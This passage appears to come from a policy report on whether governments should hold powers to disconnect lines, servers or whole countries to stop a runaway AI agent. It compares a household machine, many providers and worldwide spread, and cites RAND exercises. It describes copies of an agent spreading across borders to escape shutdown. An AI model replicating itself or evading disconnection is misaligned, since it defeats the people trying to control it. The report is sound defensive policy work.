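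The case for preparing a power to disconnect identified lines and servers seems strong. A standing power to disconnect a whole country is much harder to defend, because officials could do more damage by misusing it and would be less likely to use it in time.

### Who could act in each case?

In case A, the provider can normally disconnect the household under its contract. The police can use ordinary criminal law against an owner who refuses to stop the agent, so an emergency power would add almost nothing. If the machine is abroad, the victims' government has to ask the other country for help. Meanwhile, banks and mail services in the victims' country can refuse the agent's payments and messages.

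A prepared power would be most useful in case B. Each provider could act alone, but some would want more evidence than others, and a few might do nothing. A single order could require all of them to quarantine the customers on a verified list, and in the EU it would also settle any doubt about net neutrality. Neither American emergency power fits this case well, since one covers fixed lines only during a war or threat of war and the other covers only mobile service.

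In case C, no government can give orders to providers everywhere. Each can disconnect its own machines or suspend its international links, but copies in a country that refuses to act would keep running and could spread again later. Participants in all four RAND exercises wanted international cooperation and suggested setting up a private channel to China before any crisis. Governments could use such a channel to agree on what evidence would justify a joint cutoff and who would decide when to reconnect. Without an agreement, the first country to disconnect would face the disruption immediately and remain exposed to copies running in countries that didn't.
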